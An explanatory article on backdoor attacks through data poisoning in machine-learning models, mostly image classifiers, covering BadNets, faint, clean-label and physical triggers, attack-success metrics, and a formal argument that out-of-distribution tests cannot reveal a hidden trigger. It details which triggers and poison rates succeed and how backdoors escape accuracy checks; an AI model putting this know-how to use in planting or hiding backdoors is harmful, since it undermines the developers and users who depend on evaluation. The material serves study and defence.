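# Backdoors in machine-learning models: why robustness to out-of-distribution inputs is not robustness to poisoned training data

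## What are distribution shift, data poisoning and a backdoor?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour deliberately planted in a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves when an input contains a particular trigger, such as a small sticker on a road sign or an odd phrase in text. A common way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which an attacker adds doctored examples to the model's training data.

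Distribution shift is a more ordinary problem, in which the data a model receives in use differ unintentionally from its training data, perhaps because a hospital bought a new scanner or a wildlife camera was moved to a different forest. The model's accuracy then falls. Researchers who build models to cope with such changes call their goal "robustness", and security researchers use the same word for resistance to attack, so evidence of one is easily mistaken for evidence of the other. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, warn against this mistake with models that combine neural networks with logical rules. Earlier studies had found that such rules helped under noise and shift, and many people assumed the models were robust by design. But coping with noise does not show that a model can resist an attacker, who deliberately looks for its weak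 points.

### Training on an average

Take a model $f$ that maps an input $x$, say a photograph, to a label $y$, the name of the object in it. Training starts from $n$ labelled examples and a loss function $\ell$, which assigns a penalty to each wrong or hesitant answer. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters until the average penalty is small:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

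The name for this procedure is empirical risk minimisation. In its plain form every example has the same weight, $1/n$, whoever supplied it.

A developer wants a model that makes few mistakes on future inputs, not just on the training examples, so they count its mistakes on a separate test set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) posit a "true" distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over labelled examples. They want to know the chance of a mistake on a fresh draw from $\mathcal{D}$. Since nobody knows $\mathcal{D}$, they estimate that chance with the error rate on a test set from the same distribution. With 10,000 test images, random sampling error is at most about one percentage point either way. This reasoning assumes that future inputs also come from $\mathcal{D}$. Recht and colleagues remark that nearly all empirical evaluation in machine learning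 relies on this assumption.

Distribution shift occurs when that assumption fails without an adversary. The joint distribution of inputs and labels, $P(X,Y)$, differs between training and use. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines several kinds, two of which matter most here.

In the simpler kind, which statisticians call covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Liu and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learned to recognise chairs and bikes in photographs and then has to recognise them in paintings. A painted chair is still a chair, so the correct label for any given picture stays the same, but the model now receives pictures of a kind that its training data included few of.

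In the other kind of shift, a correlation changes between environments. Suppose that 95% of the waterbirds in a training set appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. A classifier that looks only at the background will score 95% on this set, but 50% where backgrounds are random. The correlation between background and label is spurious, meaning that the background predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it in the world. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, $P(Y \mid Z)$ changes between environments for the background feature $Z$, while $P(Y \mid C)$ stays the same for the content feature $C$, the bird itself.

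The two kinds overlap, because the bird pictures also differ in the proportions of four groups (each type of bird on each background), and the right label for a given picture may be the same everywhere. But the photograph classifier makes errors because its training data covered too little, while the bird classifier makes them because it learned a rule that worked on its training set and fails elsewhere.

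### Tests on out-of-distribution data

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that is improbable under the training distribution. An OOD test measures average performance on one or more fixed datasets that differ from the training data.

One way to test a model's robustness to distribution shift is to corrupt ordinary images. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) took the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and applied 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. This produced ImageNet-C, which contains 75 corrupted versions of the original set. For each corruption type, they add up a model's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same total for an older network, AlexNet. The final score is the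 mean over the 15 types. They ask researchers not to train models on the corruptions used in the test.

Researchers can also test a model on data from a different source than its training data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) includes tissue slides from five hospitals and wildlife photographs from 323 camera traps. A tumour detector trains on slides from some of the hospitals and is tested on slides from a different one, and the wildlife photographs are likewise split by camera. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) provides a benchmark for the shift from photographs to paintings. It contains 9,991 photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of subject, so a model can train on some styles and be tested on one it hasn't seen.

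The mildest distribution shift comes from repeating the original data collection. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, using the same sources and labelling procedure as the originals. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, far more than can be explained by sampling error, though the ranking of the models hardly changed. They attribute the drop to the new images being slightly harder.

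Whether data is out of distribution (OOD) depends on what the model was trained on, so a dataset that seems unusual to the tester may resemble the model's training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that image collections from the web already contain blur and compression artefacts, so most of the ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer OOD for models trained on them. A high score on ImageNet-C may show only that the model was trained on similar distortions. To avoid this problem, they designed six new distortions, and found that the best models now match or beat the best human observers.

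A model that withstands one distribution shift may fail under another. Koh and colleagues cite models that withstand image corruptions but not a change of dataset. For some of their datasets, they therefore report the result for the worst-performing subgroup, such as a region or demographic group. That result is still an average within a group that the benchmark's designers chose beforehand.

### Data poisoning and its three aims

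Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training examples to change what the trained model does. Modern datasets are vulnerable to it. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) observe in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that ordinary computer security tries to keep outsiders away from a system, whereas people who assemble training data often accept material from outsiders, by scraping anonymous content from the web or letting users send examples straight to a chatbot or spam filter. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that updated itself on conversations with Twitter users, and took it down in less than a day. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) list Tay as the first real-world case of data poisoning.

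Some attackers poison training data only to make the model perform badly, which is called indiscriminate or availability poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack on spam filters in which the poisoned training messages were labeled as spam but contained long sequences of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on them began to reject legitimate mail.

An attacker may also want the model to make errors on only one or a few chosen inputs, with no visible change elsewhere. This is usually called targeted poisoning. Goldblum and colleagues mention an attack on speech recognition that changes how the system classifies a particular digit when a particular person says it. The person says the digit normally, and the attacker doesn't need to alter the recording.

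With a backdoor, the attacker doesn't have to choose target inputs in advance, because any input of the right sort will work if it carries the trigger. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the different kinds of poisoning with a classifier that separates stop signs from speed-limit signs. Poisoning meant to cause general damage tilts the boundary between the classes so that ordinary stop signs fall on the wrong side. Targeted poisoning bends the boundary around one selected stop sign. A backdoor leaves the classification of ordinary signs unchanged but causes stop signs with the trigger to be misclassified, because the model has learned a strong correlation between the trigger and the attacker's chosen class.

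Poisoning that makes a model worse overall tends to show up in its accuracy, but a backdoor may not. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares both kinds of attack on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, collections of small greyscale pictures of digits and clothes. Flipping labels, which does general damage, visibly lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs. In the backdoor experiments, that accuracy stayed within 1.2 percentage points of the baseline on MNIST for every model and poison rate. The largest loss on Fashion-MNIST was 3.3 points, for a linear classifier with 20% of its data poisoned. Yet between 97% and 100% of the inputs with a trigger produced the attacker's result. These datasets are easy and 20% is a lot of poison, so the results are weak evidence about large systems.

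Adversarial examples are a different kind of attack. The training data are clean, and the attacker changes a test input to the finished model, often too slightly for a person to notice, until the model gives the wrong answer. This exploits a weakness the model already has, whereas poisoning creates one during training. Targeted poisoning and poisoning meant to cause general damage don't require any change to the test input. Backdoors do, and Vassilev and colleagues identify them as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

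### Measuring a backdoor

Suppose a firm trains a sign reader on 10,000 photographs. An attacker adds a small yellow square to 100 of the stop-sign photographs and changes their labels to "speed limit". The yellow square is the trigger, which is the pattern, phrase or condition that activates the backdoor. The answer "speed limit" is the target behaviour, which is what the attacker wants the model to do when the trigger is present. This example resembles BadNets, the first published backdoor attack, from 2017.

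The poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls. In the notation of the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), it is $\rho = |\mathcal{I}_p|/N$, where $\mathcal{I}_p$ is the set of poisoned examples and $N$ is the size of the dataset. Here it is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. The absolute number is also useful, because the same 100 examples would be 0.01% of a dataset of a million photographs.

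After training, the firm tries the model on 2,000 ordinary photographs and it gets 1,940 right. Its clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model gets right, is 97%. The attacker, meanwhile, adds yellow squares to 500 new photographs of stop signs, and the model answers "speed limit" on 490 of them. That is an attack success rate (ASR) of 98%. *SoK* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, defines ASR in just this way, as backdoor activations divided by triggered inputs. Corallo and colleagues write the attacker's two wishes as a pair of equations,

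$$f(x) = y \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(\tau(x)) = y_t,$$

where $\tau$ is the operation that inserts the trigger and $y_t$ is the target label. Clean accuracy measures how often the left-hand equation holds, and ASR the right-hand one.

The test for ASR should leave out real speed-limit signs, because "speed limit" is the correct label for them whether or not the model has a backdoor. The result should also be compared with that of an unpoisoned model, since a square large enough to cover the word on the sign would cause a clean model to make mistakes too. The firm can compute clean accuracy from its own test set, but to compute ASR it would have to know about the yellow square.

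### What the attacker can reach

The attacker in the example changed only the data, which is the weakest of three levels of access. Corallo and colleagues assume this level in their experiments. Their attacker is a malicious data supplier who can alter some of the examples but doesn't control the training or know the model's architecture. Sometimes the attacker can't choose the labels either, because experts or software assign them afterwards. An attack under that restriction is called a clean-label attack. The stop-sign attack changed labels, which makes it a dirty-label attack.

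An attacker with more access controls the whole training process. Cinà and colleagues describe a customer who lacks computing power, hands a dataset to an outside company and gets a model back. The company can train on any data it likes, and the customer never sees what it used. The customer can still check the model's accuracy on a private validation set, so a malicious company has to keep accuracy on clean data high. A tampered software library can also give an attacker some control over training.

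At the third level the attacker changes the finished weights, the numbers that training produced. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) counts this as an attack on the model and reserves "data poisoning" for attacks through the training set. The difference matters for defence because inspecting every training example will not reveal changes made to the weights afterwards.

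### Average case and worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to natural corruption as $\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big]$, the model's average accuracy over corruptions $c$, weighted by roughly how often each occurs in the world. They define adversarial robustness as $\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y)$, the model's accuracy under whichever change $\delta$ smaller than a budget $b$ hurts it most. A rare change that ruins accuracy therefore has little effect on the average but determines the minimum.

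Defending against a backdoor is a worst-case problem. A defender who does not know which trigger the attacker chose has to consider every trigger the attacker might have planted, because a single working one is enough. The attack success rate (ASR) is an average, but only over inputs containing the trigger the attacker already chose.

| | Natural distribution shift | Adversarial example | Backdoor poisoning |
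|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the change? | Nobody | An attacker, to suit a finished model | An attacker, who plants the weakness and later uses it |
| When does it happen? | Between training and use | In use only | In training, and again in use when the trigger appears |
| How do we judge success? | On average over fixed datasets, sometimes by the worst subgroup | By the worst change within a budget | By the worst trigger, whatever the clean accuracy |

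## How does poisoned data put a backdoor into an image classifier?

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) carried out the first published backdoor attack in *BadNets*. They considered the outsourced training described in the previous section, where the customer chooses the network's architecture (the number and type of its layers) and the outside company sends back the trained weights.

The customer has already fixed the architecture, so the company can't simply add a second network to detect the trigger and a final layer to choose between the two networks' answers. It has to fit the trigger detector into the weights of the ordinary network. Gu and colleagues used the training algorithm to find those weights. Much as in the stop-sign example, they copied some of the training images, pasted the trigger onto the copies, gave them the target label and trained the network on the clean and poisoned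 images together.

### Digits and traffic signs

Gu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a network that was 99.5% accurate without poisoning. The trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every clean image. They trained a poisoned network for each of the 90 ordered pairs of different digits, so that one network, for example, read a 1 with the pixel as a 5. Accuracy on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points below the unpoisoned network's, and the attack success rate was always at least 99.9%.

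Another network was trained to answer with the next digit up whenever the trigger was present. This is harder than giving one fixed answer, because the network still has to recognise the digit. The attack succeeded on 99.4% of images with the trigger, and accuracy on clean images was slightly higher than without poisoning. Some filters in the network's first layer responded specifically to the trigger.

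These results assume a powerful attacker. For some digit pairs, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size and batch size before training would converge, which someone who only supplies data couldn't do. They also used a lot of poisoned data, and describe an attack that works with "only 10%" of the training set poisoned as a success.

The traffic-sign experiment used 8,612 American road images and a network that finds signs and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. Gu and colleagues pasted a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, onto stop signs in the images, and labelled the altered signs as speed-limit signs.

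| Trigger in the training data | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

A customer who checked only overall accuracy would probably accept all three poisoned networks. Checking each class separately might make the customer suspicious, because accuracy on speed-limit signs fell more than overall accuracy did, by 12 points with the bomb.

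Gu and colleagues then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was a single photograph, but it showed that a backdoor trained with triggers pasted on by software could also be activated by a physical trigger.

In another version, the poisoned images were given random wrong labels. The resulting network correctly classified only 1.3% of signs with a yellow square. An unpoisoned network correctly classified 82% of the same images, so the square covering part of the sign accounts for only a small part of the errors.

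The backdoor also partly survived retraining. Gu and colleagues took a network trained on poisoned images of American traffic signs, kept its early layers and retrained the later ones on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. A network retrained from an unpoisoned American one correctly classified 72.7% and 70.2%, respectively.

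### Why training learns the trigger

Nothing in the training algorithm has to go wrong for this to happen. With poisoned examples in the dataset, the average penalty from the previous section splits into two sums:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\Bigg[\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{clean}} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{poisoned}} \ell\big(f(\tau(x_j)),\, y_t\big)\Bigg]$$

The left-hand sum is small if the model classifies clean images well, and the right-hand sum is small if it outputs the target label $y_t$ whenever the trigger is present. Because clean images don't contain the trigger, a model with enough capacity to learn an extra rule can do both.

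Training pushes a model to fit the poisoned examples, even if ignoring them would mean only a 1% error rate on the training set, because the usual loss function, cross-entropy, heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The penalty for each example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the label in the dataset. Take the sign reader with 9,900 clean photographs and 100 poisoned ones, and suppose it has learned to read signs but ignores yellow squares. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on each clean photograph, the penalty is about 0.01 per photograph, or 100 in total. If it gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.005 on each poisoned stop sign, the penalty is about 5.3 per photograph, or 530 in total. The poisoned photographs then account for more than four-fifths of the loss, and training continues to adjust the weights to reduce it.

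Learning to link the yellow square with "speed limit" reduces that loss on all 100 photographs at once. The model could also reduce it by memorising each photograph, but memorising one does little for the other 99. The link also works on stop signs the model has never seen, which is what the attacker needs.

Measurements in *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 20 attacks and 32 defences, support this explanation. When the trigger was blended into the whole image, the poisoned examples pushed the weights in much more similar directions than the clean ones did, especially early in training. In most of the experiments, the loss also fell faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones. The BadNets patch was an exception. The network learned it more slowly than the real task, though the ASR was high by the end. Wu and colleagues suspect that data augmentation, the random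 changes applied to images during training, often disrupts the patch because it is so small.

Poisoned data can also put backdoors into models other than neural networks. In the MNIST experiments of *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, had an attack success rate of 100% at all three poison rates. The trigger predicts the target label in a poisoned dataset, so any learner that is good at finding patterns can pick it up.

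### Faint triggers and a few dozen examples

A few months after BadNets, Chen, Liu and colleagues showed in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) that an attacker could succeed with much less access. Their attacker knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data and can only add a few labelled pictures. The attacker wants a face-recognition system, perhaps one that opens the doors of an office building, to mistake other people for an employee with access. Chen and colleagues used about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. Without poisoning, the model's accuracy was 97.8%.

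One of their methods blends a pattern $k$ into the whole picture:

$$\tau(x) = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)\,x$$

The blend ratio $\alpha$ sets how visible the pattern is. When $k$ was random noise and $\alpha$ was 0.2, people could hardly see it. Chen and colleagues added 115 such pictures to the training data, labelled as the target person. Clean accuracy stayed at 97.8%. The model identified new faces with equally faint noise as the target person 54% of the time, and this rose to 97% when $\alpha$ in the new faces was 0.5. An attacker can therefore hide a faint trigger in the training data, where someone might inspect it, and use a stronger one after training.

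Chen and colleagues also pasted glasses onto faces, and 57 poisoned pictures were enough for an ASR of about 90%. When they made the pasted glasses faint in the training pictures, 57 examples still gave an ASR above 90% with purple sunglasses, but only 7% with large black-framed reading glasses. They suggest that sunglasses are easier to learn because they change a larger area of the face. Glasses other than the pair used in the poisoned pictures did not activate the backdoor.

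The smallest attack needed five examples. Chen and colleagues made five slightly noisy copies of one photograph and labelled them as somebody else. In all ten repetitions, the model misidentified every new noisy copy of that photograph. This attack is close to the targeted poisoning described earlier, because it works only for near-copies of one picture.

The poisoned images are a small fraction of the 600,000 in the dataset, but a much larger share of the images labeled with the target's name. The dataset has about 470 images per person on average, so 115 poisoned images could make up a fifth of those with the target's label.

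Chen and colleagues also tested a network that someone else had trained on clean faces, retraining only its last layer on poisoned data. This made some triggers harder to plant and others easier. A cartoon pattern needed 1,154 poisoned examples to reach an attack success rate of 93%, but a random-noise pattern reached nearly 100% with 11.

### Keeping the labels correct

A person who checks the training data may notice a stop sign labelled "speed limit". Clean-label attacks avoid this mismatch by altering only pictures that already belong to the target class. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which reviews a US government research programme on backdoors, credits *Poison Frogs!* (2018) with introducing clean-label poisoning for images.

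Correct labels make the attacker's task harder. Suppose the attacker puts yellow squares on real speed-limit signs and leaves the labels alone. The model can already classify these pictures from the number on the sign, so the penalty on them is close to zero and the model gains almost nothing by learning about the square. In 2019, Turner, Tsipras and Madry got around this by altering each picture to make its real content harder for a network to use before adding the trigger. The trigger was then the easiest clue to the label.

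Even so, clean-label attacks often need to poison a large share of the target class. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), two of them had attack success rates of only 48% and 2% when a tenth of the target class was poisoned, so the main experiments poisoned half of it. The size of the class also limits how much of the dataset an attacker can poison. As *SoK* points out, poisoning every picture of one class in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, affects only 1% of the data. In ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the limit is about 0.1%.

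### Triggers without a fixed patch

Defenders can find a patch more easily when it looks the same in every poisoned picture, because they can search for the repeated pattern. Later attacks avoid using a repeated patch. WaNet (2021) uses a slight distortion as the trigger, bending each image as if it were printed on a rubber sheet, without adding an object or pattern. The Input-aware attack (2020) trains a second network to generate a different trigger for each image, so a trigger copied from one picture doesn't work on another.

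Wu and colleagues class both of these attacks as ones in which the attacker controls the training process as well as the data, so someone who only uploads pictures can't carry them out. But they also list SSBA, an attack that uses sample-specific triggers and needs only poisoned data.

A trigger that varies from image to image can still be easy to see. In Wu and colleagues' comparison of image quality, the Input-aware triggers were often highly visible because the method doesn't limit how much the second network can change a picture.

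### Physical objects as triggers

An attacker who wants to fool a camera has to use something the camera will see, because they can't edit the pixels after the picture is taken. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2017 with two real pairs of glasses, photographing five friends from five angles. For each friend, they poisoned the training data with photographs of the other four and with digitally edited pictures, then tested the model on the friend it hadn't seen. With sunglasses and 40 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded on every test photograph of two of the five people. For the others, it still failed on some photographs with 200 poisoned examples.

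Later work also found uneven results. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* describes experiments that used sunglasses, stickers, T-shirts and Post-it notes as triggers. These often worked, but were sensitive to the trigger's position, the viewpoint and image quality. Position can matter even for digital triggers. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a network that had learned a patch in the top left corner also responded to it in the top right, but not in either bottom corner.

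Digitally added triggers don't always transfer to real objects as well as the Post-it note did. *BadDet+* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which such triggers transferred poorly to real traffic signs, and adding pictures of physical triggers to the training data narrowed the gap. *DETOUR* (2026) applies a similar approach to object detectors, which find and label each object in a scene. Its trigger is an ordinary mug, shown in the poisoned pictures in many positions, sizes and angles so that the detector learns to respond to it anywhere in view.

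Physical triggers also give the attacker less control over timing. *FIGhost* (2025) notes that the stickers, traffic cones and footballs used in earlier attacks affect every target for as long as they are in place. It proposes fluorescent ink as a more flexible trigger for traffic signs.

### How much do the results depend on the test?

Most of these attacks come from papers that chose their own network, dataset and training settings. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) tested how much the results depended on those choices. They first reproduced four published attacks, each in roughly its original setting. Two were backdoor attacks that kept the labels correct. One was by Turner, Tsipras and Madry. The other, the hidden trigger attack, alters training pictures so that the network represents them internally much as it would a picture with the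 trigger, although the trigger never appears in the training set.

In their original settings, the clean-label attack succeeded 86% of the time and the hidden trigger attack 69%. Schwarzschild and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. Standard data augmentation, such as randomly flipping and cropping the pictures, greatly weakened all four attacks, as did a tighter limit on how much the attacker could change each pixel. Against ResNet-18, a common network, the hidden trigger attack's success rate fell to 18%. Larger trigger patches worked better than smaller ones, so results for patches of different sizes aren't comparable.

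They also found that the poison rate is a poor measure of an attacker's budget. When they kept it at 1% and changed the size of the dataset, success rates changed, with no consistent trend across the attacks.

A standard test compared the attacks on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with ordinary augmentation. Each training set contained 500 poisoned images, or 1% of the dataset. The clean-label attack succeeded 1% of the time and the hidden trigger attack 2.7%. Some poisoning attacks did better. One that needs no trigger and targets a single chosen image succeeded in 26% of trials.

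We can't conclude from this that backdoors in general are fragile. Schwarzschild and colleagues didn't test attacks that change labels, such as BadNets. These are much easier to carry out because the wrong label forces the model to use the trigger. Their results are also from 2020, and attacks have improved since.

In more recent experiments, an attack's success still depends on the setup. In *A Robust Attack* (2025), random augmentation kept the ASRs of BadNets, the blended attack and a clean-label attack below 60% for much of the training. A new attack designed to withstand augmentation did better, but was less stable on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports that most clean-label attacks become weaker when developers add AI-generated images to their training set. But the simple attack with changed labels still works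 very well on easy data, with near-perfect ASRs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST in 2026.

There is less evidence about difficult data. *SoK* reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. Most of the tests used visible patches and changed labels, and the newest of the five most popular attacks dated from 2021.

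## Why can a backdoored model pass tests on out-of-distribution data?

The poisoned networks in the previous section classified ordinary images almost as well as clean networks did. A cautious customer might therefore try harder tests, using blurred pictures, drawings or newly collected photographs. Most backdoored models pass these tests too, because the tests change the inputs in many ways but don't add the trigger, and without the trigger a backdoored model can behave just like a clean one.

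### Two different claims

Robustness to distribution shift is a property of one finished model. Let $A$ be a training procedure, $S$ an honest dataset drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $f = A(S)$ the model that results. A developer who calls $f$ robust claims that it makes few mistakes on some other distribution $Q$:

$$R_Q(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[f(x) \neq y\big] \le \varepsilon$$

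Robustness to poisoning is a property of the training procedure. An attacker can add any set of poisoned examples $P$ within some budget, say 100 examples, and the procedure then produces a different model, $f_P = A(S \cup P)$. The claim is that this model still gives the right answer when an input contains the attacker's trigger $\tau$:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[f_P(\tau(x)) \neq y\big] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every allowed } P \text{ and } \tau$$

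An OOD test estimates $R_Q$ for one model. A customer can learn little from the result about whether that model has a backdoor, because the test inputs don't contain the trigger. The result is also of little use to a developer who wants to know whether the training procedure would resist poisoned data, because it describes a single run on a single dataset. Even if that dataset were clean, a model trained the same way on the next dataset might learn any trigger that an attacker put into it.

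Neither kind of robustness implies the other. An attacker cannot poison a procedure that ignores its training data and always returns the same handwritten rule, even if that rule works badly on new data.

### How much can a backdoor change the score?

Suppose a clean model $f$ and a backdoored model $f^*$ give the same answer to every input outside a set $T$ of inputs that contain the trigger. Their error rates on $Q$ can then differ only by a limited amount:

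$$\big|R_Q(f^*) - R_Q(f)\big| \le Q(T)$$

Here $Q(T)$ is the probability that an input drawn from $Q$ belongs to $T$. Outside $T$, the two models are either both right or both wrong, so those inputs contribute nothing to the difference. Inputs in $T$ contribute at most $Q(T)$, which happens when one model is always right on them and the other is always wrong.

The distance between $Q$ and the training distribution doesn't appear in this bound. If a tester replaces all the photographs with charcoal drawings, the two models will still have equal error rates as long as none of the drawings contains the trigger. For a fixed collection of test sets, $Q(T)$ is the share of test inputs that belong to $T$. If that share is zero, the two models get identical scores, no matter how many datasets the tester uses.

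For a sense of scale, consider a patch of 30 pixels, each of which is black or white. It can take $2^{30}$ patterns, or about a billion, so a random patch matches the attacker's pattern about once in a billion times. Real pictures aren't random, but suppose that $Q(T)$ is one in a billion. The chance that a million test inputs include at least one with the trigger is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-9})^{10^6} \approx 0.001,$$

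or 0.1%. For a 95% chance of including one, the tester would need about three billion inputs.

A single hit wouldn't help the tester much anyway. In a test of a million inputs, it would lower accuracy by 0.0001 percentage points. If the model is 90% accurate, the hit would add one mistake to about 100,000 others, and the standard error from random sampling would be about 0.03 points, which is 300 times as large as the drop.

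Real backdoored models don't match clean ones exactly outside $T$. In the BadNets traffic-sign experiment, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell noticeably. To account for such side effects, the bound needs a second term, the probability under $Q$ that the two models disagree on an input without the trigger. An OOD test can detect this disagreement. But two training runs on clean data also produce models that disagree on some inputs, and the customer rarely has a clean copy of the same model to compare with.

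### A model with three weights

A very small model shows how a backdoor can stay hidden under a large distribution shift. Each input is three numbers, $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$, and the model outputs $+1$ if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$ is positive and $-1$ otherwise. In the clean data, $x_1$ lies either between 1 and 2 or between $-2$ and $-1$, and its sign is the correct label. $x_2$ varies independently of the label, and $x_3$ is always 0. Training on this data could produce the weights $(1, 0, 0)$.

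The attacker now adds examples with the trigger $x_3 = 1$, a negative $x_1$ and the label $+1$. The weights $(1, 0, 3)$ classify the whole training set correctly. On clean inputs $x_3$ is 0, so the total is $x_1$. On poisoned inputs the total is $x_1 + 3$, which is at least 1 because $x_1$ is never below $-2$.

The backdoor-free weights $(1, 0, 0)$ misclassify every poisoned example, so minimising training error will not produce them. If $w_2$ is zero and the poisoned examples cover the whole range from $-2$ to $-1$, any weights without training errors must have $w_3$ more than twice as large as $w_1$, and so contain the backdoor.

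Suppose a tester shifts the data, letting $x_1$ range from $-50$ to 50 and making $x_2$ a thousand times larger than in training. The tester could even reverse the relation between $x_1$ and the label. As long as $x_3$ stays at 0, models with weights $(1, 0, 3)$ and $(1, 0, 0)$ give the same answer to every input and so have the same accuracy. But when the attacker sets $x_3$ to 1, the poisoned model misclassifies every negative input from the original range.

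An OOD test can give a hint of the backdoor if it happens to change $x_3$. Suppose the tester adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to $x_3$. For a clean input with $x_1 = -1$, the poisoned model's total is $-1 + 3x_3$, which is positive when $x_3$ exceeds $1/3$. That threshold is 3.3 standard deviations from the mean, so the noise exceeds it about 0.04% of the time. At $x_1 = -2$ the noise has to exceed $2/3$, which happens less than once in ten billion trials. If the size of $x_1$ is spread evenly between 1 and 2, the poisoned model makes about three errors per 100,000 inputs, and the clean model makes none.

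With ten times as much noise, the error rate at $x_1 = -1$ would be 37%. Any tester would notice this, but might conclude only that the model is sensitive to noise, as many clean models are.

In images, random noise is even less likely to resemble the trigger. A square patch 16 pixels wide, with three colour values per pixel, has 768 numbers. If the trigger changes each number by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, it moves the image by $0.5\sqrt{768}$, or about 14, in one direction. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every number typically moves the image only about 0.1 in that direction, because most of the noise goes in other directions.

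### When does a learner have room for a backdoor?

The attacker in the three-weight example could use $x_3$ because the clean data left it free. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) generalized this idea into a measure they call memorization capacity. They consider problems with two labels, where the learner picks a rule with the lowest training error from a class $\mathcal{H}$. They assume that some rule $h^*$ in $\mathcal{H}$ labels everything correctly.

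The memorization capacity is the largest number $k$ of separate, non-empty sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ that the learner could memorise with arbitrary labels at no cost in accuracy. More exactly, for every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$, the class $\mathcal{H}$ must contain a rule $\hat{h}$ such that

$$\hat{h}(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\hat{h}(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1.$$

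The left-hand condition makes the rule give the attacker's desired answers on the extra sets. The right-hand condition makes it agree with the true rule with probability one on ordinary data, so a test on fresh data from $\mathcal{D}$ can't distinguish the two. By the bound above, a test on any other distribution can distinguish them only if that distribution gives positive probability to inputs on which they differ.

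Manoj and Blum proved that a successful backdoor attack exists if and only if this capacity is at least 1. They count only sets that the attacker could produce by adding an allowed trigger to inputs of the other class. With a capacity of $k$, the attacker can plant $k$ backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

The number of poisoned examples that is enough for the attack depends on the complexity of $\mathcal{H}$ and the success rate the attacker wants. It doesn't depend on how many clean examples the learner has, so the poison rate can be tiny when the dataset is large.

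If a linear model's inputs each have $d$ numbers and the clean data lie in a subspace with $s$ dimensions, the capacity is at least $d - s$. In the three-weight example, $d$ is 3 and $s$ is 2, so there is room for one backdoor. An attacker who knows the subspace can choose a trigger at right angles to it. Without any knowledge of the data, the attacker can choose a random direction, which works with high probability if $d$ is large enough compared with $s$ and there is a gap between the two classes.

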